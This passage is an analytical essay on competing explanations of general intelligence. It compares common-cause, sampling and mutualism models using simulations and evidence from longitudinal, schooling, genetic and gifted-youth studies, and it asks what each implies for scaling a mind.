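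Mutual help can therefore hide a tradeoff, as differences in budget did in the earlier example. Suppose 16 abilities help one another with a coupling of 0.05, except that verbal and spatial ability hinder each other with a coupling of −0.15. Verbal and spatial ability still correlate at +0.11 across people because the other 14 abilities help both. Every other correlation is at least 0.41. But raising one person's verbal capacity by 10 units raises their verbal ability by 11.1 and lowers their spatial ability by 0.6.

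By contrast, raising all 16 capacities by 10 units raises verbal and spatial ability by 32 each and the other abilities by 38 each. The tradeoff between verbal and spatial ability slows their growth but doesn't stop it.

Couplings could also change as a mind develops. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues kept the average coupling constant but let the individual couplings drift apart, so that some kinds of help grew stronger and others weakened or turned into competition. The simulated person's abilities diverged, and some declined after the main period of growth. The number of factors needed to describe the population kept increasing.

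### Competing for time

A negative coupling means that a higher level of one ability harms another. That isn't quite what happens to the chess player, whose French suffers from the hours she spent on chess rather than from her skill at it. De Ron, Deserno and colleagues (2023) model this more directly in *Towards a general modeling framework of resource competition in cognitive development*, where abilities help one another grow but also compete for limited resources, such as time and what the environment provides.

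Their simulations still produce a positive manifold. They also produce patterns seen in atypical development, including developmental regression, in which a child loses abilities. The original model can't produce regression with positive couplings alone, because abilities that all start low can then only rise.

To add a simple version of such competition to the running example, suppose a mind has 24 units of practice time and each ability's capacity equals the time spent on it. Dividing the time equally gives each of the four abilities a capacity of 6, as before.

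| Coupling | Time divided equally: each ability | All time on verbal: verbal | All time on verbal: each other ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 11.5 | 27 | 6.4 |
| 0.32 | 150 | 164 | 145 |

With no coupling, the specialist has only verbal ability. At the human coupling, the neglected abilities keep a little over half of their usual level, which still puts them 4 SD below average. At twice the human coupling, the specialist is far better than every human at everything, and neglecting the other abilities lowers them by only 3 percent.

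The total of the four abilities is the same however the mind divides its time, so the tradeoff is still strict. It matters less when more of each gain spreads to the other abilities, or when the mind has more time. At a coupling of 0.16, a mind with ten times as much time could spend all of it on verbal ability and still reach 64 on each of the other three.

These figures assume that the help never saturates. If it did, the neglected abilities would stay much closer to their own capacities, which are zero.

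### When a mind acquires new abilities

So far the number of abilities has stayed fixed. In the running example, new ones change the result sharply. Suppose each new ability also has a capacity of 6 and a coupling of 0.16 with every other ability:

| Number of abilities | Level of each |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 150 |
| 8 | no limit |

A mind could therefore cross the threshold by learning more kinds of things, without any coupling growing stronger. This depends on each new ability helping all the old ones. According to *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, mutualism doesn't require that, because links can be sparse, weak or one-way. If each ability received help from only three others, the level would stay at 11.5 however many abilities there were.

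In 2019, Savi and colleagues modeled this kind of growth as a network of single facts and procedures instead of broad abilities. Knowing how to add makes it easier to learn to multiply, which makes it easier to learn division. In a later commentary, *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence*, the same researchers explain that a general factor emerges from the way these pieces become connected during development, without a single cause. They call the model rudimentary but think it could also include biological and social influences.

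Scaling such a mind would mean adding facts and procedures, much as it meant adding elements in Thomson's model. In that model, an element only adds to the scores of the tests that use it, whereas here it also makes other elements easier to acquire. A new piece of knowledge with many links to others would therefore help the mind more than one with few.

In some networks, each part is either on or off. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) discuss one such model from physics, first used for magnets, in which linked parts tend to take the same state. The network changes smoothly as conditions change if the links are weak, but it can jump suddenly from one state to another if they are strong. The researchers suggest that such a jump may be how children come to understand that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't make more of it. Strong links don't cause runaway growth in such a network, because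 it reaches a ceiling once every part is on.

### All three explanations at once

The three explanations could all be true together, and the 2017 paper proposes a model that combines them. In this model, abilities help one another as they grow. Tests draw on several abilities at a time, which is the sampling explanation applied to measurement. Some abilities, such as working memory, have stronger links to the rest, so they behave rather like a common cause.

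The model also includes the environment, following an idea of the economist William Dickens. Someone who is good at basketball gets better coaching, which improves their game further. This loop depends on other people, so it might weaken for a mind that had surpassed all its potential teachers.

When some abilities are more central than others, it matters more which one is raised. Suppose memory and each of the other three abilities help each other grow, with a coupling of 0.3, and those three have no links with one another. Raising memory capacity by 10 units raises memory by 13.7 and each of the others by 4.1. Raising verbal capacity by 10 units raises verbal ability by 11.2 and memory by 4.1, but spatial and numerical ability by only 1.2 each.

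The ability with the highest loading on the general factor isn't necessarily the best one to raise. Van der Maas and colleagues showed this in 2006 with 16 simulated abilities, one of which strongly influenced all the others and had the highest loading. When they reversed every coupling, so that the others strongly influenced it instead, it still had the highest loading. Raising its capacity would help the other abilities a great deal in the first case and very little in the second.

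Combining the explanations also weakens the case for dramatic growth through coupling. If mutual help accounts for the whole correlation of 0.5 in the running example, doubling the coupling raises the multiplier from 1.9 to about 26. If overlapping tests account for part of it and the abilities themselves correlate at only 0.25, the coupling is 0.094, and doubling it raises the multiplier from 1.4 to 2.3. A common cause that made the capacities correlate would weaken the case in the same way, because it would leave less of the correlation for mutual help to explain.

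## Which explanation does the evidence from human minds favour?

Scores from adults tested once can't distinguish between the three explanations, so the useful evidence comes from how scores change when children grow up, pupils stay longer at school or people suffer brain damage. Mutualism makes the most distinctive prediction. If vocabulary helps reasoning grow, a teenager who knows more words should improve more at reasoning than one who starts with the same reasoning score but knows fewer.

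### Measuring growth twice

Rogier Kievit and his colleagues tested this prediction in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017). They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a matrix reasoning test, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. They retested 566 of them about a year and a half later.

They analysed the results with a latent change score model, which treats the difference between a person's two scores as a variable to explain. For reasoning, it says

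gain = constant + *β* × first reasoning score + *γ* × first vocabulary score + remainder

The self-feedback, *β*, is usually negative because people who already score high tend to gain less. The coupling, *γ*, plays roughly the same role as *M* in the mutualism equation. The remainder covers everything else that makes one person gain more than another. Vocabulary has a matching equation.

The researchers wrote three theories in this form. In the one-factor model, both test scores depend on a single *g*, which changes between the two occasions, and neither score affects the other. In Raymond Cattell's investment theory, people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning raises vocabulary but not the reverse. In mutualism, reasoning and vocabulary raise each other. The table shows how far each model's predictions lay from the data, where lower values mean a better fit. RMSEA, a measure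 of misfit that allows for a model's complexity, counts as good below 0.05 and poor above 0.08.

| Model | χ² (degrees of freedom) | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 30.1 (3) | 0.107 |
| Investment | 26.3 (3) | 0.099 |
| Mutualism | 0.1 (2) | 0.000 |

By a standard index that penalises complexity, the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely than either alternative to be the best of the three. The couplings between vocabulary and reasoning were modest, with initial vocabulary scores accounting for about 4 percent of the differences in reasoning gains and initial reasoning scores for about 2 percent of the differences in vocabulary gains.

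The 20 million applies to three particular models, not to the theories behind them. A *g* drawn from two tests is only what those two tests share, and the sampling explanation wasn't tested. There was also little growth to explain. Average scores rose from 29.0 to 29.6 in reasoning (0.19 SD) and from 58.6 to 59.0 in vocabulary (0.05 SD), and some of that may be due to practice at the tests.

The researchers predicted that the couplings would be stronger in younger children, who are still growing fast, and they received the data to check this only after the journal had accepted their paper. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, analysed 227 children tested at about 6, 7 and 8. The mutualism model won again, and the couplings were larger:

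| Coupling (standardised) | Ages 14–25 | Ages 6 to 7 | Ages 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary to reasoning gain | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning to vocabulary gain | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

They also checked whether their method was biased towards mutualism. They simulated 1,000 sets of scores from a model with a single growing *g* and fitted both models to each set. The method picked the *g* model 999 times.

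Neither study shows how vocabulary helps with matrix puzzles. A child with more words may be better at breaking a pattern into rules and keeping the rules in mind. Or teachers may notice the child's vocabulary and move the child to a harder class. The puzzles may also be partly verbal, a possibility raised in 2017, in which case the two tests overlap, as the sampling explanation holds.

### How a steady ability can look like mutual help

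Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) showed in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate in latent change score models* that the method can find a coupling when nobody's ability has changed, a weakness that was absent from the simulated test.

Suppose reasoning ability is fixed, but scores vary from day to day, so that a person's two reasoning scores correlate at only 0.7. Vocabulary correlates with reasoning at 0.4 on both occasions. Two people both get an average reasoning score the first time, and one of them has a vocabulary 1 SD larger than the other's. She is probably the better reasoner and was having a bad day. Her expected score on the second test is higher by

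(0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.4²) = 0.14 SD

In this example, gains vary less than scores, with an SD of 0.77, so the estimated coupling would be 0.14/0.77, or 0.18. That is about what Kievit's team found in teenagers and young adults, even though no ability in the example improves any other. The coupling comes from regression to the mean. In simulations by Sorjonen and colleagues, more reliable tests did not remove the problem.

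They then reanalysed the 2017 data with time reversed. This should turn a real positive effect negative, because a child who gained more going forwards lost more going backwards. The couplings instead stayed positive, though they were too small to be significant. When they also left the first reasoning score out of the equation for reasoning gains in a separate analysis, the effect of vocabulary fell from 0.20 to −0.02.

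That second result is weaker evidence against mutualism than it seems. In the mutualism equation, an ability's growth depends on its own level as well as on help from other abilities, so a test of the theory has reason to include both. People with large vocabularies also tend to reason well already and so have less left to gain, which could cancel the help they get. The reanalysis therefore allows two readings of the same data, and Sorjonen and his colleagues say they have criticised this evidence for mutualism without refuting the theory.

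They regard part of the 2019 study as less exposed to the problem. There Kievit and his colleagues also fitted a line to each child's three scores and tested whether children who started higher in one ability improved faster in the other. They did, with standardised effects of 0.43 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.51 from reasoning to vocabulary. This is the best evidence so far that the two abilities help each other, but it comes from 227 children and two tests. It also can't exclude a shared influence that keeps acting, such as parents who read to their children and do puzzles with them, which would give a child both a larger vocabulary at 6 and faster progress in reasoning afterwards.

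*The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)*, published in 2025, describes how one general trait that affects two narrower characteristics, each measured imperfectly, can make each appear to drive the other. This is nearly the common-cause explanation, so a single common cause could produce data that look like mutualism.

In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported that associative learning (forming and reorganising links between pieces of information) and reasoning reinforce each other in 160 Chinese primary school pupils tested three times. Ren's team had not answered a request for the data, so Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. The original model gave a positive effect of learning on later reasoning (0.29) but no significant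 effect of reasoning on later learning. Two models that reversed the order of the tests gave effects that contradicted the original model's, and a latent change score model without the adjustment for first scores gave no effect. A model with no direct influence between the abilities fitted the data very well.

*Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, a four-wave study of German primary school pupils, lists the usual faults of earlier work as having only two measurement points, small or selective samples, or crude outcomes such as grades. Even a study with many waves cannot replace an experiment. Training one skill usually improves unrelated skills only slightly, which limits how large the couplings between abilities can be, at least outside early childhood.

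### Does g strengthen as children grow?

In the mutualism model, abilities can begin unrelated and become correlated as they develop, so one might expect *g* to be weak in small children and strengthen with age. Gilles Gignac, in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested the two theories against each other. According to van der Maas and colleagues, he found that *g* was stable from about age 3 and took this as an indirect rejection of mutualism.

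A recent and much larger study provides similar evidence. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children tested in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility. As the children grew, the loadings on the general factor stayed similar, while most loadings on the narrower factors increased. Skills in school subjects seem to become more distinct without *g* becoming any stronger.

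Simple mutualism, in which correlations build up slowly through the school years, fits this evidence poorly. The version with stronger coupling avoids that problem because *g* forms early and stays stable, but it makes adults' abilities correlate almost perfectly. A defender of mutualism has to explain how *g* can form so early without becoming so strong. One way is to allow some correlation between the capacities from birth, which brings back a common cause in a smaller role.

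Gignac also objected that if broad abilities such as verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning help one another, some of them should still correlate after *g* is removed, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if these links produced exactly the pattern of correlations that a single factor would. He checked several datasets and found no such leftover correlations.

Van der Maas and Kan replied with simulations in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (2016), which show that the main premise of this argument is wrong. The running example helps show why. If all couplings are equal, a single factor reproduces every correlation exactly. If the coupling between verbal and spatial ability is a quarter stronger than the rest (0.20 instead of 0.16), the best single factor is within about 0.01 of every correlation. If it is twice as strong, the largest error is about 0.03.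 In a sample of 1,000 people, chance alone typically shifts a correlation of 0.5 by about 0.02. So the lack of leftover correlations shows that the links, if they exist, are fairly even, but it is only weak evidence about whether they exist.

The common cause looks stronger in the evidence from old age. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two thirds of the variance in how fast people's abilities change with age is shared between those abilities, compared with about half of the variance in their levels. People whose memory declines quickly tend to lose speed and reasoning quickly too, as they would if ageing wore down something that all the abilities need. Mutualism might also produce joint decline, since each failing ability would help the others less, and Kievit's team suggested studying ageing in terms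 of mutualism. But ageing doesn't affect all abilities alike, since reasoning and speed start to fall by middle age, while vocabulary and knowledge keep rising through it.

### Narrow tests and selective brain damage

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections to the sampling explanation. One is Jensen and Eysenck's complaint about narrow tests with high loadings. Another is that some seemingly unrelated tests, such as searching a display and searching one's memory, correlate highly, while seemingly similar ones, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, often correlate only modestly. The third is that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas the impairment should be general if abilities depend on widely shared processes.

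The objection about narrow tests is strong against Thomson's random version. In the running example, a test that uses *n* of the 1,000 elements correlates with a person's total at √(*n*/1000). This gives a loading of 0.71 for a test that uses 500 elements, 0.32 for one that uses 100, and 0.22 for one that uses 50. So a simple test with a loading of 0.7 would have to draw on about half of the mind's elements.

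Sampling theorists can answer this objection by dropping the assumption that all elements count equally. Suppose the variance between people is ten times as large on 40 of the elements as on the others, and every test uses those 40. A test with only 50 elements would then correlate at 0.67 with a test that uses 500. In Kovacs and Conway's theory, executive processes play this role. They may also explain the digit result, since reversing a list needs more executive control than repeating it. But this change brings the sampling explanation closer to the common-cause explanation, because 40 processes that enter every test and produce most of the differences between people behave very much like a common cause.

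Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are well established. If selective damage does occur, though, the pattern of impairment matters more than the fact that it occurs. The next table uses the running example to show what each explanation predicts when damage lowers an average person's verbal ability by 2.8 SD.

| What the damage hits | Verbal | Each other ability |
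|---|---|---|
| G, the common cause | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| The specific verbal factor | −2.8 | 0 |
| A random set of verbal elements | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| The elements that only verbal ability uses | −2.8 | 0 |
| Verbal capacity, in the mutualism model | −2.8 | −0.7, after a delay |

Each explanation is compatible with a patient who loses language and keeps every other ability. Such selective damage rules out only a mind whose elements are spread so evenly across abilities that hardly any belong to just one. Thomson's random pool comes close to this once there are ten or more tests. Selective damage suggests that elements cluster by type, as Kovacs and Conway assume.

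Mutualism, in the bottom row, differs from the other explanations in the timing it predicts. If abilities still support one another in adulthood, an injury to one should make the others decline slowly over the following years. If they support one another only while growing, an injury at age 5 should hold back a person's other abilities more than the same injury at 40. If researchers could match the injuries, this comparison would separate mutualism from its rivals more clearly than most.

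### What extra schooling raises

Changes in compulsory schooling are the nearest thing to an experiment on ordinary minds. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and districts made the change at different times, more or less at random. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) report that economists compared over 100,000 young men and estimated that each extra year of schooling added 3.7 IQ points on average.

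An IQ score is a total, so this doesn't show what had improved. To find out, Ritchie and his colleagues studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70, when all of them lived in Scotland, they took ten tests, from word memory to block puzzles. The researchers compared three models, each adjusted for intelligence at 11. In the first, schooling raised *g*, which raised scores on the tests. In the second, schooling raised *g* and also directly raised scores on two tests. In the third, it raised scores on particular tests but not *g*.

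The last model fitted best. Schooling had direct effects on seven tests, with standardised weights from 0.06 to 0.15. The largest was for remembering a story. Schooling had no direct effect on three tests of short-term and working memory: repeating sequences of taps on blocks, reversing digits, and sorting letters and numbers. In an earlier analysis of the same people, schooling was also not linked to reaction time, the kind of measure that Jensen hoped would reveal the biological basis of *g*.

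The margin was narrow, as all three models fitted well, with RMSEAs of 0.060 or 0.061. In the model in which schooling affected *g*, the weight of that effect was 0.15. The study had only one childhood test to adjust for earlier ability, and almost 60 years separated the two measurements, so a general gain could have faded before the second. *g* is also a slightly different quantity in a model where schooling directly explains part of what the seven tests have in common.

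This result is consistent with a common cause. Spearman thought that education changed specific abilities a great deal and *g* hardly at all. On his view, scores rise because schooling trains the specific factors, while the common cause stays the same. A small gain in every test would have fitted his view less well.

This result is harder for mutualism to explain, because a lasting gain in some abilities should spread to the rest. In the running example, raising the capacities for verbal ability, numerical ability and memory by equal amounts raises spatial ability by nearly half as much as it raises the other three. In the Scottish data, that ratio would give effects of around 0.05 on the three tests that didn't improve, about the smallest a sample of this size could detect. The result therefore counts against strong couplings but can't exclude weak ones. Much of the extra schooling may also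 have come after the years when abilities help one another most, since the gap between leaving school at 14 and at 16 falls late in childhood.

In the sampling explanation, schooling supplies elements, and scores rise on the tests that use them. That would explain the uneven gains, but it would explain almost any other pattern just as easily, because nobody can list the elements in advance.

The rise in scores from one generation to the next, known as the Flynn effect, is similarly uneven. Ritchie and his colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which gains were largest on tests with low loadings on *g*. *To g or Not to g*, a 2026 study of children aged 7 to 15, also found that gains differed between subtests, and its results led the researchers to expect that a subtest's gain would not be simply proportional to its loading. If better nutrition or smaller families had raised one common cause, gains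 should have been largest on the tests with the highest loadings, so whatever raised the scores acted mostly on narrower abilities.

Lövdén and his colleagues also find that people with more education enter old age with higher ability but then lose it at about the same rate as others, so schooling seems to change the level people reach and not how fast they decline. In the mutualism equation, a boost to ability fades unless it alters a capacity or a coupling, so gains that last half a century imply that schooling changed one of them.

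### Why correlated genes don't settle it

People who inherit an advantage in one ability tend to inherit advantages in others. This doesn't prove a common cause, because sampling and mutualism can also explain it.

Twin studies of shared genetic influence would give the same answer under a common cause, sampling or mutualism. In their mutualism model, Van der Maas and colleagues write each limiting capacity as a weighted sum of genes and environment. Suppose that in the running example a different set of genes affects each of the four capacities. Mutual help still carries the effect of every gene to every ability, so the genetic parts of verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5, the same as the abilities themselves. In Thomson's sampling model, a gene that improves one element improves every test that uses it.

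Single genetic variants could separate the explanations better. A variant that acts through G should affect all four abilities equally, since their loadings are equal. A variant that acts on verbal capacity should affect verbal ability about four times as strongly as each of the others, and a variant that acts on one element should affect some abilities and not others. The study would need a separate score for each ability, rather than a single IQ score per person, and a very large sample, because each effect would be tiny.

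Two facts about heritability fit mutualism better than a plain common cause. First, genes account for more of the differences in intelligence as children grow older. In the growth equation, a small child's level depends mostly on its starting point and speed of growth, and its capacity matters more as it approaches that limit. If genes act through the capacities, their influence should therefore rise with age. Second, heritability is higher for vocabulary and arithmetic, which children learn at home and school, than for tests that need little knowledge. One might expect the opposite if *g* were a basic biological property. Kan, a colleague of van der Maas, reproduced the observed pattern in simulations of the model that combines the explanations. A defender of *g* could reply that able children seek out more words and numbers, so an inherited advantage would show up on vocabulary and arithmetic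 tests as well.

*Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) draws the strongest conclusion from mutualism, that searching for the genes behind *g* or its place in the brain is pointless if *g* is only an index. This goes too far as a prediction about research results, because an index can have many causes and researchers can find them. *Relationship between cognitive abilities and mental health as represented by cognitive abilities* (2025) notes that the team's earlier brain scans predicted *g* more accurately than they predicted scores on single tasks. A real common cause would explain this, but so would noise, since a summary of many tasks contains less of it than any one task.

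### Networks fitted against factors

Researchers can also compare the explanations as statistical models of the same scores. A network model links two tests if they still correlate when all the other tests are held constant. If one common factor explained all the correlations, every pair would stay linked, because the other tests never measure the factor perfectly. In the running example, each pair of the four abilities would keep a link of 0.25. If some links are truly zero, a single factor can't be the whole explanation.

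Van der Maas and colleagues compared three models of the WAIS-III, a widely used adult IQ test: the standard model of several correlated factors, a version with *g* above those factors, and a network with its non-significant links removed. The network fitted best.

The network's fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used the same data to choose which links to drop and to measure the fit. This gives the network an advantage over models fixed in advance. Small links are also hard to tell from absent ones. If 12 tests all correlate at 0.5, a single factor implies links of only 0.08, and chance moves such an estimate by about 0.03 in a sample of 1,000. Researchers often take a link that a program has set to zero as proof that no link exists. Marsman and Rhemtulla report criticism of this practice, because there may have been too little data to detect the link.

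Even if the network model clearly fitted the data better, that would not establish mutualism. A link between two tests may mean that one ability helps the other, that both tests use some of the same processes, or that both depend on a narrower factor such as verbal ability. Missing links are evidence against a single cause acting alone, but psychologists who believe in *g* gave up that idea long ago, when they added group factors to Spearman's scheme.

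### How far the evidence goes

Within the human range, the evidence moderately favours a mixture of the three explanations. Overlap between tests is the best-supported part, since test developers have never managed to remove it. It is also the least informative, because it may explain much or little of the correlations. Some common influence is likely too, given how early *g* appears and how much abilities decline together with age, though it could consist of several processes, such as health and general brain condition. Abilities plausibly help one another develop in young children, but the size of this effect is poorly known, and much of the published support for it might be an artefact.

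Kievit's team and van der Maas's team, who have done most to promote mutualism, both expect other processes to operate alongside it. Kievit's team suggests that children differ slightly and consistently from an early age and that mutualism then amplifies these differences. That fits most of the findings above, including the stable *g* in small children, provided the amplification is mild.

The field lacks an experiment that raises one ability in a random half of a large group of young children, keeps it raised for years, and measures all the others separately. A school reform like Norway's would come close if it began at age 5 instead of 14 and the later tests reported more than a total score.

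## Do abilities stay linked in the ablest people and in larger-brained species?

Nobody has scaled up a human mind, but people differ a great deal in ability, and species differ far more. If abilities become less closely linked as minds improve, signs of this should appear among the ablest people and in comparisons between species. Abler people do seem to have more uneven abilities, though the way tests measure ability may account for some of that result. Larger-brained species tend to do better on many kinds of tasks. Yet small children do no better than chimpanzees on some tasks, even though the children's brains are already more than twice as large.

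### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

In 1927 Spearman compared two groups of children on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 among 78 ordinary children and 0.78 among 22 children he labelled "defective". He concluded that a shortage of general ability holds back everything a person does, whereas abler people are limited by their particular abilities. According to Tucker-Drob's *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (2009), Spearman compared general intelligence to fuel for specialised engines, with each extra amount of fuel adding less to an engine's efficiency. Psychologists call this the law of diminishing returns.

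Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies from a century of research and found lower correlations and lower *g* loadings in abler groups. The size of the difference varies widely between studies. Detterman and Daniel divided the people used to standardise two Wechsler IQ tests into five ability bands. The average correlation fell from about 0.7 in the band below IQ 78 to about 0.4 in the one above 122. Other researchers compared abler and less able groups with similar spreads of scores, which is fairer. Among 10,500 schoolchildren, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounted for only about 2 percentage points more of the variance in the less able group. With the same method on an American battery, it accounted for 52 percent in the less able group and 29 percent in the abler group.

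Some studies did not confirm this law. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) notes that only a little more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed it. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples* (Saklofske, Yang and colleagues) found no evidence for it in the standardisation samples of Wechsler tests from several countries. Arden and Plomin compared abler and less able British twins at 7, 9 and 10 in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (2007). Abilities were less closely linked in the abler twins at every age, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

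### Tucker-Drob's curves

Splitting a sample in two forces the researcher to choose an arbitrary dividing line. Tucker-Drob instead fitted one curve to everybody, using scores on seven broad abilities from 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101:

ability = constant + age terms + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*g* + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*g*² + remainder

If *λ*<sub>2</sub> is zero, *g* matters equally at every level, as in the ordinary one-factor model. If *λ*<sub>2</sub> is negative, each extra unit of *g* adds less than the one before. *λ*<sub>2</sub> was negative for all seven abilities in all three groups (schoolchildren, students and other adults), and significantly so in 11 of the 21 cases. The share of variance that *g* explained fell by roughly 20 to 45 percentage points between the 7th and the 93rd percentile of *g*.

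The next table shows what his estimates for adults of average age imply. The units are points on the battery's scale. A person whose score equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, which rises to 75 percent for someone 10 points above it.

| Ability | Gain per SD of *g*, near the 7th percentile | At the average | Near the 93rd percentile | *g* at which the curve turns down |
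|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 45 | 24 | 3 | 1.7 SD |
| Processing speed | 31 | 18 | 4 | 1.9 SD |
| Reasoning | 26 | 17 | 8 | 2.9 SD |
| Short-term memory | 24 | 18 | 13 | 4.8 SD |

Near the bottom of the range, people with slightly more *g* know far more, but near the top they know hardly any more. The last column shows why nobody should extend these curves to a scaled mind. The equation's squared term eventually outweighs the other terms, so an adult 10 SD above average in *g* is predicted to score 467 points below the average adult on knowledge, far below an average ten-year-old. Tucker-Drob warns that such curves are poor guides outside the range of the data and suggests trying others, including the logistic. A logistic curve would fit almost as well between the 7th and 93rd percentiles but would level off instead of falling. Whether the extrapolation shows a decline, a ceiling or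 slow endless growth therefore depends on which curve the researcher picks.

### Do the tests create the law?

If a test has too few hard questions, its best scorers bunch together near full marks. Their scores then vary little and correlate weakly with anything else, whatever their real abilities. Tucker-Drob simulated this and found that adding easy questions to a test was enough to make abilities appear less closely linked in abler people.

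Test ceilings are an unlikely explanation for his result. In his data, no test had scores piled up at either end. He used a scoring method that estimates a person's ability from how difficult the questions were, which removed the false effect in his simulation. The pattern also barely changed when he kept only people within 1 SD of average, where the tests have plenty of questions. He could not rule out that a test's easy questions measure something different from its hard ones.

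Subtler distortions are harder to exclude. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Murray, Dixon and Johnson, 2013) showed that the traditional group comparisons, which supply most of the evidence, easily produce the law or its reverse by accident. Korneev's team then tested a newer method on simulated people. The law was real in one set. A second set had no law, but the researchers slightly squeezed the scores above the average and stretched those below it, so that 3 SD above average became 2.8 and 3 SD below became 3.3. The tests' loadings fell with ability by about as much in both sets. Whether the unexplained part of each score grew or shrank with ability did distinguish the two sets, but this check failed on a third set, which also had no law but from which the researchers had removed the ablest people.

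Illness, poor motivation and trouble with the language of the test can also produce the pattern the law predicts. They lower all of a person's scores together, which strengthens the correlations among low scorers. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, reproduced the effect this way in a simulation. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, found that the same statistical quirk moves two modern signs of the law in opposite directions, so data rarely show both.

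The evidence for the law of diminishing returns is stronger for some abilities than for others. Unequal units alone could explain the knowledge curve only if a point near the top of the scale stood for about 15 times as much knowledge as a point near the bottom, which is hard to believe. For short-term memory, a factor of two would be enough. But trouble with English would lower scores most on a knowledge test. A modest effect is probably real, and Bardach and colleagues add some support, since 26 of their 34 estimates for American schoolchildren showed small diminishing returns and only two showed the reverse.

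### What the three explanations predict

In the running example, every pair of four abilities correlates at 0.5. If a psychologist could split people into an upper and a lower half by G, or in the sampling model by their total number of elements, each half would cover a narrower range than the whole population. The correlations within each half would therefore be lower than 0.5, even if no law made abilities less closely linked in abler people.

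| Version of the explanation | Correlation in the less able group | In the abler group |
|---|---|---|
| One cause whose effects add up | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One cause that acts as a bottleneck | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Random sets of elements | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mutual help, with couplings of 0.12 and 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The simple common-cause model and Thomson's random elements predict that abilities are linked just as closely in abler people. The bottleneck model predicts that the links are drastically weaker, because a shortage of G usually limits every ability in the lower half of the ability range but rarely limits any in the upper half. Process overlap theory also implies weaker links among the able.

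Mutualism with the same coupling for everyone doesn't predict Spearman's law either. In the last row, people differ in coupling. Those with a coupling of 0.20 reach an average level of 15 on each ability, compared with 9.4 for those with 0.12. Their abilities also correlate more strongly because they help one another more, which is the opposite of Spearman's law. If the law is even roughly right, large differences in coupling can't be a main reason some people are abler than others. The model would produce the law if this help levelled off at high ability.

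The evidence therefore favours models in which something general matters less once a person has plenty of it. It doesn't single out one of the three explanations, because a bottleneck can appear in any of them. In Tucker-Drob's sampling version, complex skills are built from simpler ones, so people who have mastered more of the simple skills have a wider choice of what to specialise in. Deary and his colleagues compared ability to income. Poor families spend most of their income on the same necessities, while rich families have money left to spend as they like.

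### Growing up and growing old

Data from children are a problem for both accounts. A 16-year-old can do far more than a 6-year-old, so if greater ability weakened the links, abilities should correlate less strongly among teenagers than among young children. Instead, some loadings rose during childhood in Tucker-Drob's data, and Blum and Holling found that correlations increase with age.

Tucker-Drob suggests that the demands on children rise with their abilities, so a growing child never has ability to spare, though he calls this speculation. If he is right, the law describes how a person's abilities compare with the demands of their surroundings, and has no fixed connection with how able they are. That would make it a weak basis for forecasting what happens as a mind improves, since growing up is the closest thing in ordinary life to scaling.

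Old age shows what happens to the links between abilities as ability falls. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* followed people born in 1936 from age 70 to 82 and found that their abilities became more closely linked as their scores fell. The rate at which the links tightened tracked the rate of decline. This fits the law, but it also fits an ageing process that damages all abilities at once. Tucker-Drob found a weak trend in the other direction, but he compared people of different ages, and following the same people over time is the better method.

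### Tilt among the most gifted

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, has recruited over 5,000 talented young people in five cohorts. Four of the cohorts took the SAT, an American test meant for pupils leaving secondary school, at about 12 or 13 as part of a talent search. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that testing at this age left enough room at the top of the scale to distinguish the able from the exceptional, which avoids much of the ceiling problem.

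The researchers distinguish a person's level, the sum of their mathematical and verbal scores, from their tilt, the difference between the two. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of one student who scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal ability and another who scores 500 and 300. Both tilt towards mathematics by 200 points, but their levels are 1,400 and 800.

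In the study's top 1 percent, ability level is associated with how much people later achieve, and tilt with the field they work in. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that mathematical tilt predicted patents, science degrees and engineering jobs, while verbal tilt predicted humanities degrees, books and careers in journalism.

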